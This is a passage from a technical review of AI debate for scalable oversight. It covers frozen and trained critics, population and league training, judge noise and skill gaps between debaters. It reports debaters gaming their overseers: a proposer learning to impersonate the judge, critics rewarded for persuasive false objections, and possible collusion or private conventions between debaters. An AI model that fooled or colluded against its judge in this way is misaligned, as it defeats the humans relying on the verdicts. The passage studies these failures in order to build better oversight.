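Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics gave results similar to or worse than training with no critic. They concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment, a research group whose 2026 experiments used selection as a low-compute substitute for training, found that an untrained critic gave most of the benefit and that making the critic stronger added little.

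The Arcadia method works as follows. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The judge reads every pair and gives a score J(a, c), its probability that solution a is correct after reading critique c. The researchers then simulate a better proposer by drawing n solutions and keeping the one with the highest score, and a better critic by drawing m critiques of each solution and keeping the one that lowers its score most. With unlimited draws, the proposer's choice would be the solution that achieves

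max_a min_c J(a, c),

meaning the one that does best against the most damaging critique. With an untrained critic, the minimum over critiques becomes their average.

The experiments used 28 questions about programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, because the judge favoured convincing wrong programs. Adding an untrained critic prevented the drop. Keeping the best of ten critiques instead barely changed accuracy further on any of the three tasks, but with so few questions, the researchers could not rule out a small benefit.

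Neither team clearly tested a critic from a different model lineage than the proposer's, so their disagreement can't readily be attributed to lineage. In Arcadia's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, and the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.2. The untrained critic was therefore a copy of an equally untrained proposer. Kenton and colleagues describe their critics only as "frozen API critics", presumably finished models that they queried through a developer's interface. These may or may not have been related to the proposer.

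A more likely explanation is that Arcadia's proposers had much less opportunity to exploit the critic. If a model uses a trick in one solution out of a thousand, the trick will appear among 20 random solutions only about 2% of the time, so it will rarely be available to select. Reinforcement learning can make the same rare trick routine, as happened when the proposer in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to impersonate the judge. It can also apply a trick learned on one problem to all the others, whereas Arcadia's method treats each question separately. A frozen critic might therefore hold up well against selection but fail against a proposer that has had thousands of chances to learn its weaknesses.

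The judges were also different. Arcadia's main judge gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first, so it had much to gain from a critic's analysis. When the researchers let it reason, the only large change was that it became more accurate without a critic, so the critic had less to add. Kenton and colleagues' judge reasoned at length and could solve two-thirds of the problems alone. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, recommends checking that a critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones before using it for rewards. If the frozen critics did not have this advantage, they would have added little from the start.

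If the proposer learned to exploit the frozen critic, the critic should help early in training and fail later, whereas if the critic knew no more than the judge, it should never help much. Kenton and colleagues' summary of their preliminary runs doesn't show which happened. In either case, developers would learn more by also testing a critic that they had trained and then frozen. If it worked as well as one that kept training, the critic would need skill but wouldn't need to keep adapting.

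Arcadia's untrained critic also benefited from how the researchers calculated its scores. They averaged the judge's verdict over all 50 critiques of a solution, so one bad critique hardly mattered. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, each solution typically faced a single critique. If critiques vary independently, averaging over 50 makes the random error in a score about seven times smaller. A follow-up analysis by one of the Arcadia researchers found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing more hostile critiques had little effect except in programming debates with a rebuttal. But noise alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because reinforcement learning can average out random errors over many updates.

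Finally, the critics may have differed in how readily they conceded. Arcadia instructed its critic not to concede, whereas Kenton and colleagues, in one of their prompts, instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions. Training overrode that instruction, but a frozen critic would have kept following it. If it mistook a wrong solution for a correct one, it would have told the judge that the solution was correct.

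*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why conceding is harmful. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. The proposer gives an answer and chooses between two pieces of evidence. With one, the judge rules for the truth whatever the critic replies, while with the other, the critic's reply determines the verdict. The proposer doesn't know which is which, so it picks an answer and a piece of evidence at random and changes them only after losing.

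If the critic always concedes when it can, there is a one-in-four chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive evidence. In that case the proposer wins every round and never learns the right answer, so the expected number of wrong answers over T rounds is at least T/4. If the critic always objects, the proposer loses with every combination except the right answer and the conclusive evidence, and it finds that combination after an average of 1.5 losses. Always objecting is a fixed rule that needs no training, so in this example a frozen critic is enough to lead the proposer to the right answer, as long as the critic doesn't concede.

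### Would a different opponent solve these problems?

A new opponent would not remove the incentive to attack correct solutions. Any critic that earns 1 − J gains by making the judge reject a solution, regardless of which company developed the critic or whether it shares weights with the proposer. A model from another lineage trained under the same rules would probably learn similar spurious attacks, perhaps in a style that the judge finds harder or easier to resist. Freezing the critic would prevent it from learning such attacks, but also from adapting to the proposer's new tricks.

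Changing the rules addresses the incentive more directly. Developers could let the proposer reply last, have both sides make their final statements at the same time, or penalise a critic when the proposer shows that an objection is false. For programming tasks, they could require the critic to name an input on which the program fails, and reward the critic only if running the program confirms the failure.

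One of Arcadia's debates shows why such a check would help. The question was about a random walk on a branching network, and the program used a simple formula for the average number of steps to visit every point. For a network with a centre and two end points, the formula gives 6. One critique mistakenly gave the same figure, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. Another critique gave the right figure as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

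The correct figure is 5. The walk reaches the first end point in one step. Each attempt to reach the other then takes two steps, back to the centre and out again, and succeeds half the time, so the walk needs two attempts on average. The judge correctly concluded that the program was wrong, but the critique that persuaded the judge was wrong too. Selecting or training a critic for its effect on the judge rewards false arithmetic that convinces the judge.

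Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic of solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash model, which let them separate the critic's knowledge from its ability to persuade. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved slowly when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to sway or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. A critic with more knowledge might therefore have had the same trouble convincing the judge.

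Shared blind spots may still do harm. A critic may classify most solutions correctly and still miss the errors that its own base model makes, and the experiment did not measure those separately. A critic from another lineage could help with these errors. To show this, researchers would need to count how many of the proposer's undetected errors the new critic successfully explains to the judge. The proposer's overall accuracy could stay the same even if the critic found more errors, because the judge might not believe the critic.

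Lechner and colleagues question whether opposition is always the best way to learn. In another of their examples, debaters who each try to minimise their own avoidable losses can get half the questions wrong, while debaters who work together to learn the truth make at most one mistake. But this comparison assumes the cooperating debaters' goal is to find the right answer. Developers use debate partly because they can't be sure of that, and cooperation between debaters with other goals could amount to collusion.

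Lechner and colleagues' results on judging errors hold for every possible pair of debaters, however they behave towards each other. In ordinary online learning, where a learner sees the answer after each prediction, k false answers need not cause many more than k extra mistakes in the long run. Debaters see only the judge's verdict, never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any number d greater than 1, there are problems that cooperating debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. No choice of opponent can make up for an unreliable judge on such problems. These are worst cases constructed for the proof, so wrong verdicts may do less harm in real debates.

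## What does training against a population of opponents add?

In the training runs described so far, each debater faced a single opponent, usually the latest version of one model. A debater trained this way learns to beat that opponent, but may forget how to beat earlier ones. Training against a population of opponents is meant to prevent this. Researchers developed this method for board games and video games, where the rules determine who wins. Its use with language models is much more recent, and most of that work involves games other than debate.

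### How a learner can go in circles

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors, and its developers train each new version to beat the one before. The first version always plays rock, so the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock, which makes it the same as the first. A chart of win rates would still look like steady progress, because every version beats its predecessor in every game.

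The result is different if each new version responds to all earlier versions. It picks the move with the highest average score against their moves, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If two moves tie, it picks the one its predecessor didn't play.

| Version | Earlier rock, paper, scissors | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Rock |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | Paper |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | Paper |
| 4 | 1, 2, 0 | Scissors (tied with paper) |
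| 5 | 1, 2, 1 | Scissors |
| 6 | 1, 2, 2 | Scissors |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3 | Rock (tied with scissors) |
| 8 | 2, 2, 3 | Rock |
| 9 | 3, 2, 3 | Rock |

The record now holds four rocks, two papers and three scissors. An opponent who knew that the program mixed its moves in these proportions could gain an average of 0.11 points per game. If the pattern continues to version 900, the record holds 301 rocks, 299 papers and 300 scissors, and the possible gain falls to about 0.001. The mixture approaches an equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Ding (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that when several agents learn at the same time, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so "optimal" often has to mean an equilibrium.

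Only the overall mix of moves across versions stabilizes. An individual version, such as version 900, still plays the same move every time, so anyone who knows that move can beat it. To benefit from the averaging, developers have to use the whole mixture of versions or train one final model to imitate it.

Debaters could similarly cycle through styles of argument. A critic that objects to skipped steps does well against short proofs, so the proposer learns to write long ones. The critic then learns to look for slips in long calculations, and the proposer returns to short proofs, which the critic can no longer attack effectively. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of cycling in their debate training, so training against a population may fix a problem that such runs don't have. But one run on mathematics can't rule out cycling in other settings.

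### Ways to train against many opponents

*Fictitious self-play* extends the averaging idea to games too large for a tally of moves. Developers save copies of the model as it trains, and train the current model to beat copies drawn at random. In one version, a second network learns to imitate all the model's past behaviour, and developers use this network at the end. However, most saved copies are old and weak, so a model that faces them all equally often will spend much of its time beating opponents it can no longer learn from.

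*Policy-space response oracles* choose the opponents more carefully. "Policy" means a way of playing, and an "oracle" is any procedure that finds a good answer to a given mixture of policies, which in practice means a training run. For debate, the procedure would work as follows:

1. Start with a few proposers and critics.
2. Have every proposer debate every critic, and record the average share of the judge's votes that each proposer wins.
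3. Calculate the equilibrium mixture of proposers and of critics from this table.
4. Train a new proposer against the mixture of critics, and a new critic against the mixture of proposers.
5. Add both to the population and repeat from step 2, until new members no longer do better than the existing mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, the procedure starts with rock and adds paper, the best response to it. Paper beats rock, so the mixture is then all paper, and the procedure adds scissors, which beats paper. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. The procedure stops there because no new move can improve on that mixture.

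A small debate example shows what the mixture does. Suppose two proposers and two critics produce these invented vote shares for the proposer:

| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer 1 | 70% | 40% |
| Proposer 2 | 30% | 60% |

At equilibrium, the two proposers appear equally often, while critic 1 appears a third of the time and critic 2 two-thirds. Each proposer then wins 50% of the votes on average. A new proposer would train against critics drawn in these proportions, and would be worth adding if it won more than 50%. All these percentages come from the judge's votes, so if a trick fools the judge, the procedure will find an equilibrium among debaters who use it.

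*League training* adds exploiters, opponents that train only to find weaknesses in particular targets and beat them. The main agents, which developers intend to use, train against current and past members of the league. An exploiter may play poorly in general, but once it finds a weakness, it joins the league, and the main agents have to learn to defend against it. In debate, an exploiter could be a critic that trains only against the current proposer. Buhl and colleagues use much the same idea in their test for withheld effort.

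*Population-based training* addresses the different problem of using a fixed amount of training well. Many models train side by side, and the weakest periodically receive the weights of stronger ones, with small changes to those weights or to settings such as the learning rate. This spreads improvements quickly, but it doesn't stop cycling unless the models also play each other and keep playing old opponents. It can also make the population less varied, because it replaces weak but unusual models with near-duplicates of strong ones. In debate, this could remove the only critic that detects a certain kind of error.

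### Why a little noise can help

The theory behind these procedures assumes that someone can compute a best answer, which is hard in debate because there are so many possible arguments. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what a player can achieve with access to an oracle. They measured regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by using the best single action throughout.

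If a player always gives the exact best answer to everything its opponent has done so far, an opponent who does the same calculation can predict its next move, just as anyone can predict each row of the rock-paper-scissors table. An efficient player that relies on an oracle for these best answers may have regret that grows with √N, where N is the number of possible actions. If an argument is a string of 1,000 binary digits, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so this bound on regret is useless.

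The remedy is to add random numbers to the past scores before choosing the best answer. The player then still favours what has worked but is hard to predict. Over T rounds, its total regret grows only as √(T ln N), so its average regret per round is of the order of

√(ln N / T).

For the 1,000-digit argument, ln N is about 693. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring a constant factor, the average regret is about 0.26 after 10,000 rounds and 0.08 after 100,000. The number of arguments now matters much less, though tens of thousands of debates are still a lot.

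Chen and colleagues also ran a proof-of-concept debate experiment, in which they tried two ways of adding noise to the feedback that debaters respond to. They report that this improved debate outcomes in certain scenarios. The experiment is closer than the other language-model work here to debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it, but it tests noise within a debate rather than training against a population. The theory also requires an oracle that finds the best reply to an argument, which no language model does reliably.

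### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, is the best-known case of league training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Nature* in 2019. StarCraft is partly like rock-paper-scissors. An early attack beats a player who spends everything on growth, a solid defence beats the early attack, and growth beats a player who overspends on defence.

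The league had twelve learners. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's races. Three main exploiters trained against the main agents, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Each learner regularly added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. The developers also periodically reset exploiters to their starting weights so they would look for new weaknesses instead of getting better at exploiting an old one.

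A main agent played about a third of its games against current main agents and most of the rest against frozen players, which the league sampled according to the agent's chance x of beating each one. One rule gives a player a weight of (1 − x)^k, where a larger k concentrates play on the hardest opponents. Another uses x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about equal strength. Suppose an agent beats three frozen players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Under the first rule with k = 2, they would make up 1%, 28% and 71% of its games against the three. Under the second rule, the shares would be 18%, 50% and 32%. Both rules reduce the main waste in plain fictitious self-play, which is games against opponents the agent almost always beats.

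AlphaStar reached the top human league, Grandmaster, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. In the developers' comparisons, plain self-play produced strong agents that still lost too often to some of their earlier versions. Also training against past opponents largely fixed this, and adding exploiters made the main agents stronger still.

These results support using populations to prevent forgetting, but the setting was unusually favourable. StarCraft's rules decide every game correctly, so an exploiter that wins has found a real weakness in its target. In debate, an exploiter may win by exploiting a weakness in the judge instead. Adding it to the league would then teach the proposer either to withstand misleading attacks, which could be useful, or to copy them. AlphaStar's agents also started by imitating human players, and each learner used 32 specialised processors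 for 44 days.

### A population of language models with a checkable reward

*PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these ideas to a language model. Its population consisted of teachers, which wrote small programming problems, and students, which tried to solve them. A Python program checked every answer, so no judge was involved. A teacher's reward was the share of its student's attempts that failed, or zero if they all failed. If the student succeeded in two of eight attempts, the teacher's reward was 0.75. This rewarded teachers for writing problems that were hard but possible.

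All members of the population shared one frozen seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each had its own small trained adapter, like those Arnesen and colleagues used for debaters. In the main experiment, four teachers and four students trained for 200 steps. The system was more likely to pair teachers with students of similar strength. Every ten steps, it replaced the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student, each with a modified copy of a better one or a blend of two. The replacements took seconds to make and recovered the level of the members they came from within 10 to 20 training steps.

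For comparison, a single adapter both wrote and solved the problems. It soon solved nearly everything it wrote, because the problems became trivial. One of its programs at step 100 just multiplied a number by three. The population's problems grew longer and more complex. Its members also did better on benchmarks that played no part in training:

| Benchmark | One adapter | Population average |
|---|---|---|
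| HumanEval+ (programming) | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.3 | 27.0 |
| Average of seven mathematics benchmarks | 34.1 | 38.2 |

Most of this improvement may have little to do with population size. One teacher and one student with separate adapters avoided the collapse and beat the single adapter on most benchmarks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that separating the two roles caused most of the improvement. Results with eight teachers and eight students varied by benchmark, but they evaluated that run after only half as many steps.

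The PopuLoRA result is a reason to test separate weights in debate, but it isn't enough to predict what the test would show. The single adapter's problems didn't stay hard, even though its two roles had opposed rewards, and a debater with shared weights could drift towards easy criticism in the same way. However, Kenton and colleagues saw the opposite, with their shared-weight critic becoming more aggressive as training went on. The settings also differ, because a model that writes its own problems can make both its jobs easier by choosing simple ones, whereas a debater has to answer the questions it is given.

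The comparison also gave each adapter equal training, so the main population received eight times as much in total as the single adapter. The single adapter collapsed early, so it might not have used extra training well, but the experiment doesn't settle this. The error bars show differences among interacting members of one population, so they don't measure how much the result would vary across repeated runs.

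The students' success rate rose and fell throughout training. Creus Castanyer and colleagues interpret this as an arms race, in which teachers find harder problems and students catch up, but cycling would produce the same pattern. The problems also grew more complex and varied, which is evidence against pure cycling, though matching late students against early teachers would test this more directly. As described, the system pairs only current members, so it has no archive of old opponents to prevent forgetting.

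### When members of the pool judge each other

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used three populations that mixed model lineages. The first had four general models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. The second had eight models from different academic projects. The third had nine specialised models, at least five of which were versions of the same Qwen model.

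In each duel, two models answered the same instruction, and the other models in the pool scored each answer from 1 to 10. Neither contestant criticised the other's answer, so the duel was not a debate. The answer with the higher score won, and the models then trained on the outcome. Winning raised a model's reputation, which gave it more influence as a judge. A simple algorithm called the "leader", which gave the study its name, picked the instructions. It favoured instructions that the models could answer but not perfectly, and on which the two scores differed by a suitable amount.

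Because the reward comes from the pool, its members can reinforce shared mistakes. If most judges accept a certain false belief, a model that repeats it wins duels, gains reputation and has more influence over later verdicts. When two unrelated models duel in the nine-model pool, at least five of the seven judges are versions of one Qwen model. Hahn and colleagues also warn that someone who controls one member could manipulate duels to raise that member's reputation and distort the training of all the others. A debate with a separate judge avoids this feedback loop, though the judge can still be wrong.

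In the paper's main result, the method beat every alternative tested in all three pools, on average over 12 benchmarks. The closest competitor was Sparta Alignment, an earlier method with the same duels and reputations but randomly chosen instructions. The best version of the new method led it by 2.1% to 7.4%, but that version also used a different training algorithm. With the same algorithm as Sparta, the new method averaged 54.8 against Sparta's 52.4 in the specialised pool, 54.0 against 53.3 in the academic pool, and 57.6 against 57.9 in the general pool. These comparisons measure the value of choosing instructions well. They provide little evidence on whether different opponents are better than copies, since no pool consisted of copies.

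Results for individual models in the academic pool cast doubt on the value of rotating through different partners. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the best model before training and the best model after training on the same kind of task.

| Benchmark | Best model before training | Best model after training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.0 | 79.0 |
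| MBPP (programming) | 63.9 | 63.2 |

Weaker members may still have improved by learning from stronger ones, but a developer who owned the best model would have gained nothing from training it with seven others. Hahn and colleagues emphasise a more positive finding, that training on mathematics raised the best MBPP score to 96.3. That figure needs an independent check, because no method in their main comparison scored above 64 on MBPP with this pool, and it is hard to see why training on mathematics would add 32 points on MBPP but nothing on mathematics itself.

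They also varied how they matched opponents. By default, the system started with badly matched opponents and moved towards evenly matched ones, and the best model solved 86.5% of the MATH problems. Moving in the opposite direction gave 87.8%, always choosing the closest match gave 87.5%, and always choosing the most distant gave 86.1%. The default ran for eight rounds of training and the other three for two, so these figures don't show which method is best. With the default matching, pools of four, six and eight models reached 87.5%, 88.0% and 86.5%.

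With 956 test problems, each of these scores has a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. The differences are therefore too small to justify recommending a pool size or a matching rule. The scores also provide no evidence that a larger or more varied pool is automatically better. One possible reason is that each pair of models meets less often in a larger pool.

### Agents that work only with familiar partners

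Two agents that train together can also come to depend on each other's habits. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in cooperative games. In one example, each player receives 1 point if at least one of them works, and a player who works loses 0.4 points. In one stable outcome, one player works and earns 0.6 points, while the other does nothing and earns 1.

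Suppose two pairs train separately, and each ends up with one worker and one idler, so both pairs look successful. If the two idlers meet, they score nothing, and if the two workers meet, both spend effort on work that only one needed to do. Cross-play reveals a weakness that neither pair's training results would show.

Qu and colleagues found this pattern in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. With a standard training method, one agent always learned to stand still while its partner carried the onions. Performance dropped sharply when they paired agents from different training runs. In the card game Hanabi, where players give hints about each other's cards, agents can develop private codes that a new partner can't interpret. Agents trained by the standard method were also less reliable with unfamiliar partners in this game.

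The third game, Tag, is the most relevant to debate because it includes an opponent. Two chasers trained against a runner with a fixed policy. Their performance fell sharply when they faced a runner they hadn't met in training, even though the rules were unchanged. A proposer that trains against one frozen critic could have the same problem.

Their solution doesn't use a population. Each agent trains with an imaginary partner that tries to do as much harm as possible while staying close to how the real partner behaves. In symbols, an agent with strategy x chooses x to maximise

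min over p of [U(x, p) + KL(p, q)/τ].

Here q is the real partner's strategy, p is the imaginary partner's, and U is the agent's expected reward. KL is a standard measure of how far p departs from q. The imaginary partner minimizes the whole expression, so the KL term penalizes large departures from the real partner's strategy. A larger τ lets it depart further. An agent that would otherwise idle has to allow for a partner that stops working, so under this training it learns to do some of the work itself. In Overcooked, idling disappeared once τ was large enough, and total reward rose. In Tag, the agents did slightly worse in training but much better against agents they hadn't trained with.

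Qu and colleagues then tried the method on language models in a consensus debate about school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained four Qwen models of different sizes and paired each with partners it hadn't trained with. Both members of a pair had to answer correctly. The new method scored higher than standard training for all six pairings, and the largest gain was from 71.1% to 84.8%. It also helped when the partner was a small Llama model without this training. Because these tests compare two training methods with unfamiliar partners, they don't measure how much worse a language model does with an unfamiliar partner than with a familiar one. The evidence for that drop comes from the games.

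Some researchers object to training against populations on practical grounds. Designing a set of opponents that differ in useful ways takes guesswork for each new task, and training against all of them soon requires too much compute for large language models. Training against imaginary versions of a single opponent takes much less compute. But these versions behave much like the real opponent, so they're unlikely to raise an objection that depends on knowledge it lacks.

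### Who decided what counted as winning

The strongest population results come from settings where a rule or a program determined the reward.

| Work | Population or pairing | Source of the reward or result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | League of current and frozen players | Rules of the game |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Teachers and students on one base model | Python program that checks answers |
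| Qu and colleagues, games | Training partners, then strangers | Rules of the game |
| Hahn and colleagues | Pools of different models | Scores from other models in the pool |
| Chen and colleagues | Two debaters | A judge's decision |

Debate is meant for questions whose answers can't be checked directly. Training against a population makes a noisy judge more of a problem in one respect, because a population searches a wider range of arguments and so is more likely to find one that fools the judge. Once one member finds such an argument, copying between members can spread it quickly. Rewarding debaters based on a direct check prevents this, since a wrong program fails its tests even if it looks persuasive. Developers could start population training on mathematics or code, where they can see whether debaters are becoming more accurate or just more persuasive, before moving to questions without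 known answers.

### What a shared base model leaves unchanged

Training against a population can help with several problems. Frozen earlier versions penalize forgetting old skills, which discourages cycling. Varied opponents discourage a proposer from relying on one critic's peculiarities. Changing critics also makes private conventions between proposer and critic less useful, because a signal that softens one critic's criticism has no effect on the next.

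None of these benefits requires opponents built from different base models. Six critics trained from one base model with different random starting points can have different habits, and an archive can consist entirely of one model's earlier versions. But these opponents all share the base model's blind spots, so all six critics may miss the same important objection, and the proposer would never have to answer it.

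Training can sometimes remove such a blind spot. If one critic writes the right objection and the judge accepts it, reinforcement learning will make that objection more common, and copying can pass the skill to other critics. Having more critics write more critiques makes this first success more likely, but the chance still depends on the base model. If each critic finds the flaw in one attempt out of 10,000, six critics making 100 independent attempts each have about a 6% chance of finding it. A critic from another lineage that finds it in one attempt out of 20 would almost certainly do so within 100 attempts.

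A population with several lineages could supply such a critic while still protecting against cycling. The gain would be smaller than the number of developers suggests, because models from different companies also share many errors. If the population's members differ in strength, a rule that removes the weakest could discard the critic with the most unusual knowledge, because overall win rate doesn't show which errors only that critic catches. Developers could instead keep any critic that wins with valid objections no other member raises, though checking that the objections are valid requires known answers or a reliable judge.

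### What it would cost

If each training run trains one proposer and one critic together, six runs produce six of each, enough for 36 different pairings. At roughly $250 per run, the reported cost of one small debate run, the six runs would cost about $1,500.

The estimate assumes that all six runs use models, hardware and amounts of training similar to those behind the $250 figure. It excludes failed runs and repeats. Running the whole experiment three times would cost $4,500. Training a separate pair of debaters for every cell of the table would cost 36 × $250, or $9,000. These figures don't apply to frontier models, whose training runs are far larger.

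The $1,500 also leaves out evaluation. With 500 debates per pairing, the full table takes 18,000 debates, and the judge's accuracy in each cell would have a margin of error of up to about four percentage points. If accuracy were clearly lower in the thirty pairings that didn't train together than in the six that did, that would suggest that debaters had overfitted to their partners. Response oracles also enlarge the table, since adding a seventh proposer and a seventh critic creates 13 new pairings.

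Six separate runs are also not yet population training, because their debaters meet only during evaluation. If the debaters train against one another but each takes part in the same number of debates as before, they write about the same amount of text. Keeping several opponents available does require extra computing, but relatively little if they are adapters on a shared base model. On one machine with eight GPUs, Creus Castanyer and colleagues estimate that 200 steps take 61 hours with one adapter, 80 hours with eight and 110 hours with sixteen. Eight adapters would take 31% longer than one because they share most of the computation.

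Opponents built on different base models can't share computation this way. Each must be loaded and run separately, and if a developer offers a model only through an interface, outsiders may not be able to train it at all. The population that needs the least memory and computation, a set of adapters on one base model, is therefore also the most likely to share blind spots. A developer could compromise by training many adapters on one base model and adding a few frozen critics from other developers. The adapters would keep changing as they trained, and the outside critics would sometimes raise objections that the base model tends to miss. But Kenton and colleagues found frozen critics no better than none, so the outside critics might help only if the rest of the population keeps the proposer from learning to exploit them.

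## What is lost when the two debaters are unequal in skill?

A critic from another developer may see errors that a copy of the proposer would miss, but it will seldom be exactly as skilled as the proposer. As Irving and colleagues warned, a much stronger proposer can defend a falsehood that the critic can't refute, so the verdict is unreliable. A weak critic may miss the fault, or find it but explain it too badly to convince the judge.

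### Turning wins into ratings

The Elo formula introduced earlier, w = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), gives the share of debates, w, that a debater with a d-point lead is expected to win. A 200-point lead means winning about 76% of debates. Solving for d gives d = 400·log₁₀(w/(1−w)), so a debater who wins 60% of the time is about 70 points ahead.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) rated 20 debaters in a tournament. They made the debaters from four language models. One method was to sample several arguments and keep the most persuasive. The judge couldn't read the science-fiction stories that the questions were about, so it had to rely on the debaters' arguments and on quotations that a program had checked against the text.

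These Elo ratings measure skill at convincing one particular judge. When Khan and colleagues asked for longer arguments, the ratings rose, and when they used a different judge, the ranking of some debaters changed. Part of an Elo gap may therefore come from differences in length or style.

### Swapping sides

Having each debater defend each answer once can separate the effect of skill from the effect of truth. Let u be the number of points a debater gains by defending the true answer instead of the false one. If debater A is d points more skilled than debater B, A's lead is d + u when it defends the true answer and d − u when it defends the false one. The table shows the results for an invented value of u, 200 points.

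| Skill gap | Judge right when the stronger debater defends the truth | Judge right when the weaker debater defends the truth | Average | Same answer wins both debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| 200 | 90.9% | 50.0% | 70.5% | 50.0% |
| 400 | 96.9% | 24.0% | 60.5% | 25.6% |

With a gap of 400 points, measured accuracy would be 97% if the stronger debater were always assigned the true answer and 24% if the weaker debater were.

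Swapping sides also helps when nobody knows the true answer. If the same debater wins both times, skill probably decided the result, and a developer can set that question aside. If the same answer wins both times, the odds that it is true are 10^(2u/400) to 1, which here is 10 to 1. The skill gap d doesn't change these odds, because it raises the true answer's odds of winning in one debate and lowers them by the same factor in the other. But a wide gap leaves fewer questions with a usable verdict.

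This assumes that u is the same for every question and that the two verdicts are independent. A judge that already believes the wrong answer may choose it both times. The debaters' own beliefs matter too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) calculates separate ratings for debaters arguing for and against their prior beliefs. Since models often believe the true answer, some of the apparent advantage of arguing for the truth may come from arguing for what they already believe. If both debaters believe the same falsehood, each may argue better for it, and swapping sides would then make their shared mistake look reliable.

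By the earlier rough estimate, the GPT-4o-mini judge in Jiang and colleagues' GPQA debates was right 92% of the time when Claude had the correct answer and 21% when GPT-4o did. Under the Elo model, those figures imply a skill gap of about 330 points and an advantage of about 100 points for defending the correct answer. This calculation is crude because it ignores verdicts for answers that neither debater defended, but it suggests that Claude's greater skill influenced this judge far more than having the correct answer did.

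### Stronger debaters on both sides

Higher skill helps the judge if both debaters have it. In the tournament by Khan and colleagues, debaters won more often when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, judges were more accurate if the debaters had higher ratings. With the most persuasive debaters, people chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

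In consultancy, by contrast, where one model argues unopposed for its assigned answer, judges were less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. Consultancy resembles a debate against an opponent too weak to contribute, so this difference suggests that improving only one debater could make judges less accurate. The study did not test this directly by measuring how judge accuracy changes as the skill gap between two debaters widens.

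Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge had chosen wrongly and concluded that the most common cause was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the debater had picked poor quotations. This happened even though both debaters were copies of the same model. An honest debater less skilled than its opponent would presumably make such mistakes more often.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller benefit from stronger debaters across a broader set of nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and questions about images. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, higher-rated debaters made the judge more accurate. When everyone had the same information, the debaters' ratings were closer together and judge accuracy varied less. The advantage of defending the truth grew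 with skill only on the tasks with a hidden article.

Khan and colleagues' debaters did well largely by finding the right passage for a judge who had not read the story. A proposer–critic debate about a proof or a program is closer to the tasks without hidden information, so making both debaters stronger may not help as much there.

### How far behind can the judge be?

In most debates the judge is weaker than both debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this gap rather than one between the debaters. In their debate game, one model played both debaters and another was the judge. Models with higher general ratings were better judges, but stronger debaters did not win more often against the judge. They had expected this because any gain in one debater's persuasiveness would be offset by an equal gain in the other's. If only one debater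 became stronger, there would be no matching gain to offset it.

Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate how often weaker models could successfully oversee a model with a general rating 400 points higher, using intermediate models as stepping stones where that helped. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, compared with 13.5%, 10.0% and 9.4% for three other oversight games. Debate's lead is misleading. A judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

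The estimate is also an extrapolation. The general ratings came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. The tested models' ratings spanned only 274 points, and the debate experiments used 20 questions from each of four datasets. The results support the view that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, but they don't show exactly where debate stops helping.

### When a critic knows more than the judge

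*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines how good a critic has to be. One model wrote both the answer and the critique, and a weaker model from the same family judged whether the answer was correct. The critic could agree with the answer if it found no fault. For comparison, the model also argued for its answer with no critic.

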